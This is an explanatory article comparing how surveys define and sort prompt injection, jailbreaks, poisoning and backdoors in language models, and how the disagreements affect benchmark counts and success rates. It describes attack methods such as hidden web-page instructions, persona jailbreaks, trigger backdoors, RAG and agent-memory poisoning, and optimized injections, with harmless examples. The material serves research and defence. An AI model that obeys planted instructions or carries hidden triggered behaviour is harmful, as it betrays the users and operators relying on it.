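# How surveys of attacks on language models define and sort them, and what the disagreements do to benchmarks

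## What are prompt injection, jailbreaking, poisoning and backdoors?

Prompt injection, jailbreaking, poisoning and backdoors are four kinds of attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that read email, browse the web and write code. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions in an attacker's text that go against those of the application or the user. A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or pattern.

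These are working definitions. Many surveys define the terms differently, and some use "prompt injection" for attacks that would count as poisoning under the definitions above.

### How a deployed model reads its input

A language model produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software developer Willison (2022) explained in *A new AI game* that the prediction depends on thousands of earlier tokens and the model's training, so nobody can give a model a rule and rely on the model to follow it.

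Those earlier tokens are the model's context. In an application, the context usually holds a system prompt, where the developer sets out the task and the rules; the user's messages; and outside data, such as web pages, emails, documents or the output of other programs. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research), write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, for system prompt, user message and data. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d purely as material to work on, but it receives all three as one stream of text.

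Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old flaw in software that uses databases. Programs often build a database command by pasting a user's entry, such as a name, into a prepared line of code in the language SQL. If the user types SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never executes the values. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. One OpenAI model of the time already took "instruction" and "input" as separate fields, but attacks in the input field still worked.

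Chat systems now mark where each part of the context begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from vendors' documents, the platform's system prompt is near the top, the user's message is in the middle, and web pages and tool outputs are at the bottom, with no authority. A model learns this ranking from examples, and nothing in the context enforces it. Damianakis and Psounis cite controlled measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data. They also report that since late 2025, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have publicly described prompt injection as a problem that developers can contain but not solve.

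### Attacks at run time

Prompt injection and jailbreaking both happen at run time (also called test time or inference time), when people use a finished model. The attacker only needs a way to get text into the context and doesn't change the model.

**Prompt injection** became widely known through a harmless example. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when told to translate a sentence into French, would print a mocking phrase instead if the sentence contained an instruction to do so. Adding a warning about such tricks to the original instructions did not help. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in a post the next day, and many accounts date the term from that post.

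The term is four months older. In August 2025 Willison credited it to a social media user, @himbodhisattva, who had asked on 13 May 2022 whether an equivalent of SQL injection was possible against services built on GPT-3. The flaw was known slightly earlier. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and published the report on 22 September. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives a matching account, in which Jon Cefalu reported the flaw privately in May and Goodside reported it publicly in September.

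In these early cases the attacker was the user, typing straight into the application, which is called direct injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that the attacker could be someone else, and introduced the term indirect prompt injection for text placed in content that the model will later read. For example, a recipe website could hide a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI system to end its summary with a joke about penguins. A visitor who asks for a summary of the recipe gets the joke as well. The victim is now the user, who has done nothing unusual. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions the user could not see still affected Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They also noted that prompt injection takes less skill and money than backdoors and other attacks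 on a model's workings, and almost no control over the model.

Suppose developers trained a chatbot to refuse to write insults. If a user gets it to write them by asking it to play a rude pirate in a comedy, that is a **jailbreak**. The user has got around the model's own training without overriding an application's instructions. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. One message can therefore be both, and authors disagree about how to classify it.

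Fortune (2023) traced the word "jailbreaking" to the ways people get around restrictions on devices such as iPhones to add their own apps. Chatbot users took it up within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The AI Incident Database's *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022) reproduces a post from the forum LessWrong, written almost a week after the release, in which a user set out to collect "jailbreaking methods" and said people had broken the safety features in less than a day. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues still put the word in quotation marks. They used it for a technique that users had reported, typically an imaginary scenario in which the chatbot has no restrictions. A passage that Willison (2023) posted in March applied the word more broadly, to users tricking ChatGPT into behaving badly. The term seems to have spread among users before researchers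 defined it, which may be one reason its meaning is so loose.

### Attacks at training time

Training time is when developers set the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. It includes fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further to adapt it to a new task. An attacker at this stage must be able to alter the training data or the training process, and the damage remains in the model for whoever uses it.

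This way of dividing attacks is older than today's language models. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presented a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) already treated it as standard to separate "causative" attacks, which manipulate training data, from "exploratory" attacks, which exploit the trained classifier.

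**Poisoning** is causative. If a prankster edited hundreds of web pages to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a developer trained a model on those pages, the model might repeat the error to all its users. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) traces the first examples of poisoning to three computer security papers from 2006. One of them, *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006), dealt with programs that learn to recognise computer worms from suspicious network traffic. Its title uses the word "injection", so poisoning was in the literature before the vocabulary had settled.

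Biggio and colleagues defined poisoning as injecting specially crafted points into the training data. They reasoned that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but can often contribute new data to it, for instance where a security company collects malware samples. They attacked a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, trained on 100 images to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. In the runs they illustrated, one crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The definition carried over to large language models, though the figures do not because these models learn from vastly more data. Some authors have since stretched the definition to cover data that a model only looks up while in use.

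A **backdoor** is planted before the model goes into use and set off at run time. A harmless one might sit in a translation model that works normally until a message contains the word "marmalade", and then answers with a limerick. Cinà and colleagues date backdoor poisoning to 2017, the year in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described a "backdoored neural network" and its "backdoor trigger". In their scenario a customer pays an outside company to train a model, and the company is malicious. The company has two aims:

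- The model must pass the customer's checks. If a* is the lowest accuracy the customer will accept, the model's accuracy on the customer's own test data must be at least a*.
- On any input that contains the trigger, the model must give a different answer from the one an honestly trained model would give.

Ordinary testing will miss such a model because the customer's test data do not contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues built a classifier for American street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. With a yellow Post-it note as the trigger, accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. They then retrained a backdoored network on Swedish signs, as a customer might, and the backdoor survived. Accuracy was 25% worse on average on images with the trigger.

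They planted their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set, but their attacker could also change the learning algorithm's settings or set the weights by hand. Poisoning is therefore a method of attack and a backdoor is one possible result, and either can occur without the other.

### Other definitions in use

Cinà and colleagues instead list backdoor attacks as one of three kinds of poisoning, alongside indiscriminate attacks, which lower a model's accuracy in general, and targeted attacks, which cause errors on chosen inputs. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) departs further from the working definitions by including "virtual" prompt injection under prompt injection. This training-time attack gives a model a predetermined behaviour, so the attacker doesn't need to put any instruction into the prompt later.

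Definitions can also change between versions of the same paper. In *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) define jailbreaking as getting a model "to do or say unintended things through prompting", which is broad enough to include most prompt injections. They state in a footnote that they revised their definitions after an earlier version, so anyone citing the paper's definition of a jailbreak has to specify the version.

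### Surveys, taxonomies, benchmarks and success rates

A survey reviews and organizes the published work on a subject. Cinà and colleagues, for example, covered more than 100 papers on poisoning, with about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences. Most surveys of attacks contain an attack taxonomy, a scheme that sorts attacks into named categories by stated rules. The property a taxonomy sorts by is its axis. Greshake and colleagues sorted indirect injections by the threat they pose, such as fraud or the theft of information, because they expected techniques to change faster than threats. Damianakis and Psounis sorted injections by how the attacker constructs the text and left out the attacker's goal.

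A good taxonomy shows gaps in the research. When Cinà and colleagues matched defences to the attacks that researchers had tried them on, they counted around fifty for backdoors triggered by a small patch added to an image and eleven for backdoors whose triggers have a meaning of their own.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models or defences on equal terms. Benchmark designers commonly take their categories from surveys and earlier papers. Some start with the categories and write or collect test cases for each. Others gather attacks first and label them afterwards, as Schulhoff and colleagues did with HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest in which more than 2,800 people attacked three language models. The researchers compiled a list of 29 techniques by collecting those named in earlier work, merging duplicates and adding new ones from the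 contest, with one definition for each. Where two earlier papers had used nearly identical names for different attacks, they replaced both names. They then had GPT-4 sort 1,000 of the contest's prompts into these categories, and its labels agreed with their own about 75% of the time.

Damianakis and Psounis examined more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections and found that none used a standard set of categories. Some datasets only label each text as an attack or not, while others describe the technique in free text. Two datasets can contain the same attacks under different names, so inconsistent labels alone are not evidence of narrow testing.

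A benchmark run usually produces an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts or attack goals that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Damianakis and Psounis write the judge as a function that takes the model's response R and the attacker's objective O and returns true or false. In their formulation, the attacker looks for the text most likely to make the judge return true. A benchmark instead averages over the attacks it includes, so the ASR can be low even when one attack works every time.

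The success rate also depends on what counts as a success and which attempts are included. In HackAPrompt, the model had to output a set phrase or a hidden key, and an attempt failed if ChatGPT produced the phrase and then kept talking. Schulhoff and colleagues report that 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts in their set of formal submissions succeeded, compared with 7.7% of the 560,161 in the practice area, where contestants tried out ideas. Both sets had the same challenges and choice of models, but people mostly submitted prompts that they had already seen work.

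## How do recent surveys sort the four attacks?

Surveys of attacks on language models mostly use the same four names (jailbreaks, prompt injection, backdoors and poisoning) but group them differently. Some authors list jailbreaks alongside prompt injection, some treat prompt injection as a kind of jailbreak, and some treat jailbreaks as a safety problem rather than a security one. Some classify backdoors as a kind of poisoning, others as a kind of jailbreak. Authors also disagree about how to classify poisoned documents that a model looks up while in use.

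Seven surveys from 2025 and 2026 sort the attacks in different ways. Two sort mainly by when an attack happens. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) uses three phases, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses eight stages. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) sorts by the kind of damage. *On large language models safety, security, and privacy* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) first separates the three concerns in its title. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which also covers bias, hallucination and other subjects, simply lists three threats. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has four categories. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) covers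 only jailbreaks, but uses the word for most of the other attacks too.

These seven surveys are a small sample. Six came from a reading list that favoured contrasting schemes, and one came from a literature search. Moia and colleagues found 81 earlier reviews of language model security and privacy, and Damianakis and Psounis compare 44 schemes in a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another. The counts below cover only the seven surveys, so they show how far schemes can differ but not how common each arrangement is.

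| Survey | Main division | Jailbreak and prompt injection | Backdoor and poisoning | Poisoned retrieval data | Can one attack have several categories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Parhi | Training; inference; availability and integrity | Side by side | Backdoor is a type of poisoning | With training-phase poisoning and backdoors | One each in the summary tables |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Eight stages of a system's life | Jailbreak can be a kind or a goal of injection, but also has its own entry | Backdoor is a special case of poisoning | In several places | Yes, by design |
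| Moia and colleagues | Confidentiality; integrity; availability | Jailbreak is a result, and malicious prompts are one way to get it | Backdoor is a result of model poisoning | Its own entry among the poisoning threats | One kind of damage, but several methods |
| Zhang and colleagues | Safety; security; privacy | Jailbreak under safety, injection under security | One category, two definitions | No category | The aim is one each |
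| Yang and colleagues | Jailbreak; injection; poisoning and backdoors | Side by side | One category, one definition | With poisoning and backdoors | At least one paper appears under two headings |
| Liao and colleagues | Prompt attacks; optimized attacks; model theft; attacks on applications | Side by side | Out of scope | Planted instructions are indirect injection; data poisoning is out of scope | One each in the summary table |
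| Mao and colleagues | The attack's impact; the attacker's access | Injection is a kind of jailbreak | Backdoor is a kind of jailbreak, beside tampering with training data | Jailbreak | Yes |

Three of the seven surveys place jailbreaks and prompt injections side by side, and the other four each arrange them in a different way. None of the seven schemes treats the two terms as synonyms, although Moia and colleagues observe that earlier work often does. Three surveys make backdoors a type or result of poisoning, two merge backdoors and poisoning into one category, one puts backdoors beside data tampering, and one leaves out both backdoors and poisoning. Three surveys group poisoned retrieval data with poisoning, one puts it under jailbreaks, one puts it in several places, and two have no clear place for it.

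Xu and Parhi define all four attacks, as do Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, but both surveys contain entries that don't fit their own definitions. Zhang and colleagues define jailbreaks, backdoors and poisoning, but mention prompt injection only as an example of something else. Liao and colleagues cover only jailbreaks and prompt injection, and define both.

### What the main categories are based on

Xu and Parhi sort attacks mainly by when they happen. They put poisoning and backdoors in the training phase, and jailbreaks and prompt injections in the inference phase, when people use the model. Their third group, "availability and integrity attacks", covers denial of service, which overloads a system, and attacks involving watermarks, the hidden signals that identify text as machine-written. They describe this group as belonging to the deployment of a service, but its name refers to what the attacks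 damage. Overloading a chatbot with prompts that take a lot of computation happens at inference time, so that attack fits two of the three groups.

Xu and Parhi's training phase also includes attacks that involve no training. One is ICLAttack, in which the attacker poisons the examples that a prompt gives the model to imitate. They note that this needs no fine-tuning. Another, the Trojan Activation Attack, alters the model's internal signals while it is running. A company that relied on this category to judge what attackers need might protect its training data and overlook its prompts.

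The same survey divides jailbreaks into direct and indirect ones, but the terms mean something different for prompt injection. In an indirect jailbreak, the attacker types in the request but disguises it, for instance by giving the model a persona or splitting the question into innocent-looking parts. An indirect prompt injection comes from an outside source.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also sort attacks by time, but the stage is only one of their five labels. The others are the security objective at risk, what the attacker can do, the mechanism of the attack, and the layer where a defence could work. They let attack names overlap because real attacks often combine several. In their example, an indirect prompt injection arrives in a poisoned document, hides behind unusual characters, leaks the system prompt and sets off a tool with too many permissions. This attack could count as injection,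 poisoning, prompt leakage and tool misuse if it were sorted by mechanism alone.

Such labels keep information that a single category would lose, but they make counting harder. If a reviewer labelled 100 attacks this way, the category totals could add up to far more than 100, so the percentages would not be comparable with those from a survey that puts each attack in only one category.

Moia and colleagues use the classic three-part division of computer security. Confidentiality attacks steal information, integrity attacks tamper with a system or its behaviour, and availability attacks disrupt it. Of the 52 threats the survey lists, 28 are to integrity, 17 to confidentiality and seven to availability. It classes both training-data poisoning and role-play jailbreaks as integrity threats with the goal of "LLM misuse". It separates them only at a finer level, as "data infection" and "LLM prompting".

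Moia and colleagues cite a single paper for threats of all three kinds: stealing the keys that give access to a paid service (confidentiality), hijacking an application's output (availability) and getting an application to run database commands (integrity). In their tables, they also record how the attacker gets in, though this doesn't determine the main category. They list eleven strategies, such as direct prompts, indirect prompts, poisoning and stolen credentials, and some threats can use more than one.

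The division between safety and security is harder to apply. Zhang and colleagues define safety as a model's reliability in the absence of external threats, and security as its ability to withstand adversaries. They put jailbreaks under safety, with bias and hallucination. But they describe a jailbreak as a set of techniques for evading a model's safety mechanisms, and a person using those techniques is an adversary. By their own definitions, jailbreaks seem to belong under security. Perhaps they were thinking of the harmful output, which is the kind that safety training is meant to prevent.

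Zhang and colleagues changed the categories because, they say, earlier surveys classified backdoors as a privacy problem, did not clearly separate jailbreaks from other adversarial attacks, and treated safety issues as security issues. They argue that a developer who mistakes an adversarial attack for a jailbreak may choose a defence that doesn't work. This is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, not a measured result.

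Liao and colleagues define each category by a different feature of the attack. "Adversarial prompt attacks" work through the prompt and include jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage. "Optimized attacks" use an algorithm to improve the attack. "Model theft" is defined by its goal, and "attacks on application of LLMs" are defined by their target. A prompt injection written with an optimization algorithm and aimed at an email application would fit three of the four categories.

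Mao and colleagues treat every attack in their survey as a jailbreak, and they sort the jailbreaks in two ways. The first is by whether the attack affects training or inference, and whether it works on the prompt, the model's reasoning or the model itself. The second is by whether the attacker can see the model's internals (white-box) or only its inputs and outputs (black-box), and then by whether the target is a text model, a model that also handles images or sound, or an agent.

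### Jailbreaks beside, above and below injection

Even surveys that put jailbreaks and injections side by side separate them for different reasons. Xu and Parhi describe a jailbreak by its aim, getting around a model's safeguards, and an injection by the weakness it exploits, models' trouble telling user input from developer instructions. One attack can therefore be both, as it can under Damianakis and Psounis' definitions.

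Liao and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from injections by method, using two attacks with the same aim. They imagine a model that must not print "hello world". One user tells the model that it is a robot that greets customers with those words. This is a jailbreak, because the user has built a scenario in which the forbidden output makes sense. Another user asks for the time, then tells the model to ignore the question and print the phrase. This is an injection, because the added text displaces the original task. The forbidden output is the same in both cases, so a benchmark that checked only the output couldn't distinguish the attacks.

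The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaks is less clear in how Liao and colleagues treat obfuscation, which includes misspelling words or replacing them with synonyms to get past filters. They classify it as prompt injection. They say it works because safety training covers a narrower range of text than the huge range models learn from, so an unusual wording may get an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues list the same kind of gap as one of two basic causes of jailbreaks. Xu and Parhi also count it as a jailbreak when someone translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic to avoid a refusal.

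Hashemi Natanzi and Tang relate jailbreaking to prompt injection in more than one way. In their definitions, jailbreaking can be "a subclass or goal of prompt injection", and injection also covers other aims, such as stealing data or misusing tools. One table treats "prompt injection and jailbreak" as one family, while a table of security objectives gives them separate rows. The separate rows are the most informative because they show jailbreaks as mainly a threat to integrity and safety, whereas direct injections also threaten confidentiality, privacy and control over what an agent does. With a merged row, a reader might have concluded that every jailbreak puts private data at risk.

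Moia and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a result that an attacker achieves, usually but not always through malicious prompts. Their list includes an attack that jailbreaks a model by flipping individual bits in the hardware's memory while the model is running, which a prompt-based category would exclude. Their scheme has no general category for prompt injection. Injections are spread over several entries, so a reader who wanted to count them would have to go through the list and decide case by case.

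Mao and colleagues, writing about agents, use "jailbreak" most broadly, for an attack that makes an agent depart from its assigned task. In their example, a user asks a shopping agent to add 20 apples to the cart, and an attacker gets it to add 10 bananas instead. Developers don't train models to refuse such purchases, so this isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense. If the attacker did it by planting text in a web page, most other authors would call it an indirect prompt injection.

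Their formula for attacks on text models is just as broad:

x* = argmaxₓ P(M(x) = y_attack)

Here M is the model, y_attack is the output the attacker wants, and x* is the input most likely to produce it. The formula doesn't require y_attack to be harmful or forbidden, so it also covers an attacker who wants the model to recommend a certain brand of toothpaste.

Almost the same formula can define prompt injection. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on how models handle changes to their input, describes an attacker who adds text δ to a user's query x. The attacker looks for the δ that makes an undesirable response most likely, within a limit on δ's complexity. The paper then lists "various jailbreak techniques" as special cases of prompt injection, the reverse of Mao and colleagues' arrangement. Both definitions describe a search for text that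 produces a chosen result, but neither specifies which results or routes belong to which attack.

Other authors distinguish prompt injection by how the instructions reach the model. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which combines a taxonomy with a study of benchmarks, limits prompt injection to instructions that arrive through external sources, such as web pages, files and tool descriptions. This definition excludes the direct injections of 2022. The taxonomy has 316 of its finest categories under jailbreaking and 47 under prompt injection. Some of that gap may reflect the amount of research on each attack, but some may come from the definition, since counting direct injections as prompt injection would probably move categories there from jailbreaking.

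### Backdoors, poisoning and retrieved documents

Xu and Parhi call a backdoor a special type of data poisoning, and many of their examples fit that description. In one, the attacker rewrites some of the training sentences with a particular grammatical structure, which becomes the trigger. But their "weight-based" backdoors don't fit. In BadEdit, for example, the attacker changes a small part of the model's weights directly instead of corrupting a training set.

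Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a backdoor as a hidden trigger in the training data or the model's architecture, and poisoning as contaminating the training set so that the model learns wrong associations or performs worse overall. But they then say they will make "no special distinction" between the two, and discuss both under one heading, along with BadEdit. Readers therefore can't tell from the heading which papers deal with which attack.

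Moia and colleagues instead broaden "poisoning" to include attacks that don't involve data. They separate training-data poisoning, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals, from model poisoning, in which the attacker needs that knowledge and changes the model's parameters. They discuss backdoors in connection with model poisoning, especially in ready-made models downloaded from public repositories. Backdoors therefore stay under poisoning only because the term is broader.

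Attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) are hard to place in any of these schemes. In RAG, a system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's context before the model answers. An attacker who plants a false document in the collection can change the answer without changing the model's weights.

PoisonedRAG is a well-known attack of this kind. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as naming Bill Gates as the head of Apple, then writes a passage in two parts. One part makes the search system likely to retrieve the passage for that question, and the other leads the model to give the false answer. Xu and Parhi place the attack in the training phase, among backdoors that attackers create by modifying the training dataset. But they also describe the system as retrieving the false passage at inference time, from a database outside the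 model.

Yang and colleagues' survey has a similar mismatch. They define poisoning and backdoor attacks together as manipulating training data so that a model fails in use, but they include an attack that plants a few poisoned entries in a retrieval database and, as they note, requires no training. They may have put it in this category because researchers call it poisoning.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that poisoning can occur in document retrieval, as well as in training, an agent's memory and the descriptions of its tools. They warn that "poisoning" alone is too vague because what the attacker poisons can vary so much. But they define poisoning as altering data or feedback so that the model "learns" the attacker's preferred behaviour, which doesn't describe a model that has merely read a false document. Their tables list RAG poisoning separately from "poisoning/backdoors" and include indirect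 prompt injection among the risks of the retrieval stage.

Moia and colleagues list RAG poisoning in its own row among six threats to development. It is the only one of the six that they assign to chatbots, applications and agents already in operation. They assign the other five to building or adapting a system. This seems fair, because RAG poisoning corrupts a system's materials but takes effect while people are using it. However, a reader who looked only at the heading would miss that the attack takes effect during use.

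Mao and colleagues treat attacks on retrieval as jailbreaks. One of these is AgentPoison, in which the attacker plants malicious examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base. When a user's message contains a trigger the attacker designed, the agent retrieves the examples and follows them. Mao and colleagues call this a backdoor attack, and it relies on poisoned data, but they classify it as a white-box jailbreak of agents, so a reader looking for poisoning among their categories could miss it.

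### Attacks that change category

The disagreement is clearest when different authors put the same attack in different categories, as they do with JudgeDeceiver. It targets systems in which a language model judges several answers and picks the best. The attacker builds a practice dataset that imitates the judge's task, then uses an optimization algorithm to find text that steers the choice. A company could use it to make an AI search engine favour its own pages.

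Xu and Parhi classify JudgeDeceiver as a prompt injection, in a subgroup for attacks that use optimization. Liao and colleagues call it "an optimized prompt injection attack" but put it under "optimized attacks", a main category separate from the one that contains prompt injection. The two surveys agree on how the attack works, but place it differently because Liao and colleagues make optimization a main category instead of a subgroup.

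The surveys also disagree about the Vocabulary Attack, in which the attacker searches for a single harmless-looking word that changes a model's answer when added to the prompt. Xu and Parhi again classify the attack as prompt injection, whereas Liao and colleagues put it under attacks on applications. Xu and Parhi place it among injections that use manually written text, but the attacker finds the word by optimization, so it could equally have gone in the other subgroup with JudgeDeceiver.

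An attack's name sometimes seems to influence where surveys place it. The 2023 survey of adversarial attacks mentioned earlier lists virtual prompt injection under prompt injection, as the name suggests. Xu and Parhi list it under backdoors and data poisoning, which fits its method of poisoning the examples used for fine-tuning. This difference matters more than the placement of JudgeDeceiver, because prompt injection implies an attacker who can add text to a finished model's input, while backdoors and data poisoning imply one who can alter its training data.

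A single survey can also put the same attack in several categories. Mao and colleagues list ReNeLLM, a method that uses language models to rewrite harmful requests and wrap them in fictional scenarios, under "jailbreak chain", "prompt rewrite" and "scene nesting". Yang and colleagues discuss one paper, on a jailbreak that spreads from agent to agent, under both image attacks and jailbreaks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* handles such cases by classifying the method separately from its output. Its example is GCG, an automated method that finds strings of characters to add to a prompt. The result might be an obfuscation attack, a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

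Surveys also classify defences differently. "Erase-and-check" removes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what is left, to detect harmful requests disguised by added text. Yang and colleagues describe it as a defence against jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues discuss it as a defence against adversarial attacks, which they classify under security. They put jailbreaks and the defences against them under safety, so a developer who read only their section on jailbreaks would miss it.

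These choices can change how many works a survey counts under each attack. The summary table in Liao and colleagues' survey lists four works under prompt injection. JudgeDeceiver, the Vocabulary Attack and HouYi (an attack on applications built around language models) appear in other categories, although the text describes all three as prompt injections or as extensions of earlier work on prompt injection. Including them would bring the count to seven.

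## Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

Whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection depends mostly on how an author defines prompt injection. If an injection has to override someone's instructions, many jailbreaks are not injections, because people can jailbreak a model that has no instructions to override. Nearly all jailbreaks are injections if the definition covers any manipulative prompt.

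Authors have treated the relationship in five ways:

- The two attacks overlap, and neither contains the other.
- Injection is a technique and jailbreaking is a goal.
- The route decides. Injection comes through outside data, and an attack that the user types is something else, usually a jailbreak.
- Jailbreaking is a form of direct injection.
- The two terms mean the same thing.

### Overlapping attacks

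Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Willison defines injection as an attack on an application by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model. If nobody has joined trusted and untrusted text, there is no injection. This test comes from the comparison with SQL injection that gave prompt injection its name.

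Willison thought the distinction mattered because the possible harm differs. A jailbreak usually results in an embarrassing screenshot. At worst, the model helps someone commit a crime, though he had not heard of a real case by March 2024. The harm from an injection depends on what the application can do. A translation app might start talking like a pirate, but an assistant with access to email could send a company's sales figures to a stranger. Willison also warned that a detector trained on jailbreaks might catch a request for a dangerous recipe disguised as a grandmother's story, yet miss an email containing instructions to forward those figures.

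Each kind of attack can help with the other. Some safety rules, such as ChatGPT's restrictions on generating images, are in the chatbot's system prompt rather than the model's training, so an injection can get around them. Strings of characters that researchers developed for jailbreaking can also defeat defences against injection, especially defences that use AI to detect it.

Damianakis and Psounis use a more exact test, in which the attacker's text must override the system prompt or the user's message. Without either to override, "an attack is not an injection, however it is phrased". If an attacker gets a support bot to recommend a competitor, the bot has broken only the application's rules, so the attack is only an injection. The grandmother story, sent to a model with no system prompt, is only a jailbreak. In their ranking of authority, jailbreaks target the top level, which holds the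 developer's hard rules and the safety training, and injections target the levels below.

Because of this definition, they left benchmarks of harmful requests with no system instructions out of their data. They kept techniques that began in jailbreak research, such as giving the model a persona, if attackers also used them in injections. The same technique can therefore count as either attack, depending on what it overrides.

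*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the overlap between jailbreaks and direct injections. In both attacks, an authenticated user asks for something the agent should refuse. The attack is a jailbreak if the objective in the user's prompt is outside the set of objectives the agent may pursue, and a direct injection if the objective is in that set but conflicts with the operator's instructions.

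For example, a customer who gets a service agent to explain the company's confidential pricing method has carried out a direct injection, though an internal auditor might be allowed to ask the same question. A request for a biological weapon is a jailbreak because no role would make it acceptable. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) separates the two attacks in the same way. Siu and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore resist every jailbreak and still be open to direct injection.

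These definitions conflict when a user overrides an operator's rule to get instructions for a weapon. Damianakis and Psounis would call this both an injection and a jailbreak. Siu and colleagues describe direct injection as leading to a task that the safety rules permit, so they would call this attack only a jailbreak.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) also distinguishes the two attacks by what the attacker wants. It describes injection as taking over a system's task and jailbreaking as getting content that breaks a policy. It adds that the two often combine, since an injection that takes over an agent may lead it to use its tools unsafely.

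### A technique and a goal

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also attributes the difference to the attacker's objective, but it defines only jailbreaking by objective. It defines injection by method, as an attack that exploits the mixture of trusted and untrusted text. Li and Fung object to comparisons of this kind, although an earlier version of their survey contained one.

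In the preprint of *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, Li and Fung (2025) made "prompt injection and jailbreaking" one of four categories of threat, alongside adversarial attacks, misuse by criminals and the risks of autonomous agents. They described the pair together, as inputs that override either a model's intended prompt or its built-in safety rules. In a table, they already called jailbreaking "goal-oriented" and noted that it often uses prompt injection.

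In the journal version, Li and Fung call the taxonomies in earlier surveys "often conceptually muddled and inaccurate". Their example is a list that has prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate kinds of attack. They argue that the two can't be in the same list because prompt injection is a technique and jailbreaking is an objective. A single attack can therefore involve both. They renamed their own category "inference-time attacks via prompt manipulation" and now treat the attacks in it as forms of prompt injection, which attackers use for goals such as jailbreaking or prompt leaking (getting a model to reveal its system prompt).

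The best argument for this view is that the technique and the goal can vary independently. An injection can have many goals, and an attacker can jailbreak a model without using an injection. Li and Fung mention backdoors planted during training, and Moia and colleagues list a jailbreak that flips bits in the hardware. Any scheme that puts one term under the other will misplace some of these attacks.

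The objection doesn't apply to every list that has both terms. Liao and colleagues separate them by method, so both categories describe techniques and can belong in the same list. The drawback is that a "jailbreak" then need not defeat safety training, as in their "hello world" example, where the forbidden phrase is harmless.

Li and Fung's own scheme has a different weakness: its idea of injection is very broad. It includes the automated attack GCG, whether or not there is a system prompt to override, and putting words at the start of the model's reply. The same part of the survey covers Weak-to-Strong, an attack that doesn't depend on manipulating the prompt. The attacker uses two small models, one safe and one unsafe, to shift the probabilities with which a larger model chooses its next word. If all these are injections, the label conveys little except that the attack happens at run time.

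Damianakis and Psounis also separate technique from goal, but they define injection more narrowly, requiring it to override something. This lets them say which jailbreaks involve an injection.

### The route of entry

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* limits prompt injection to instructions from outside sources, so its taxonomy classifies attacks typed by the user according to their effect, usually as jailbreaking. "Instruction hijacking", which many other authors would call direct injection, makes up 27 of the most specific categories under jailbreaking. Another seven categories, for extracting system prompts, are under information disclosure.

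If both groups moved to prompt injection, it would grow from 47 categories to 81, and jailbreaking would shrink from 316 to 289. Jailbreaking also has 36 categories for abusing what an agent can do. Even if those moved too, jailbreaking would still have more than twice as many categories as prompt injection, so the definition accounts for only part of the gap.

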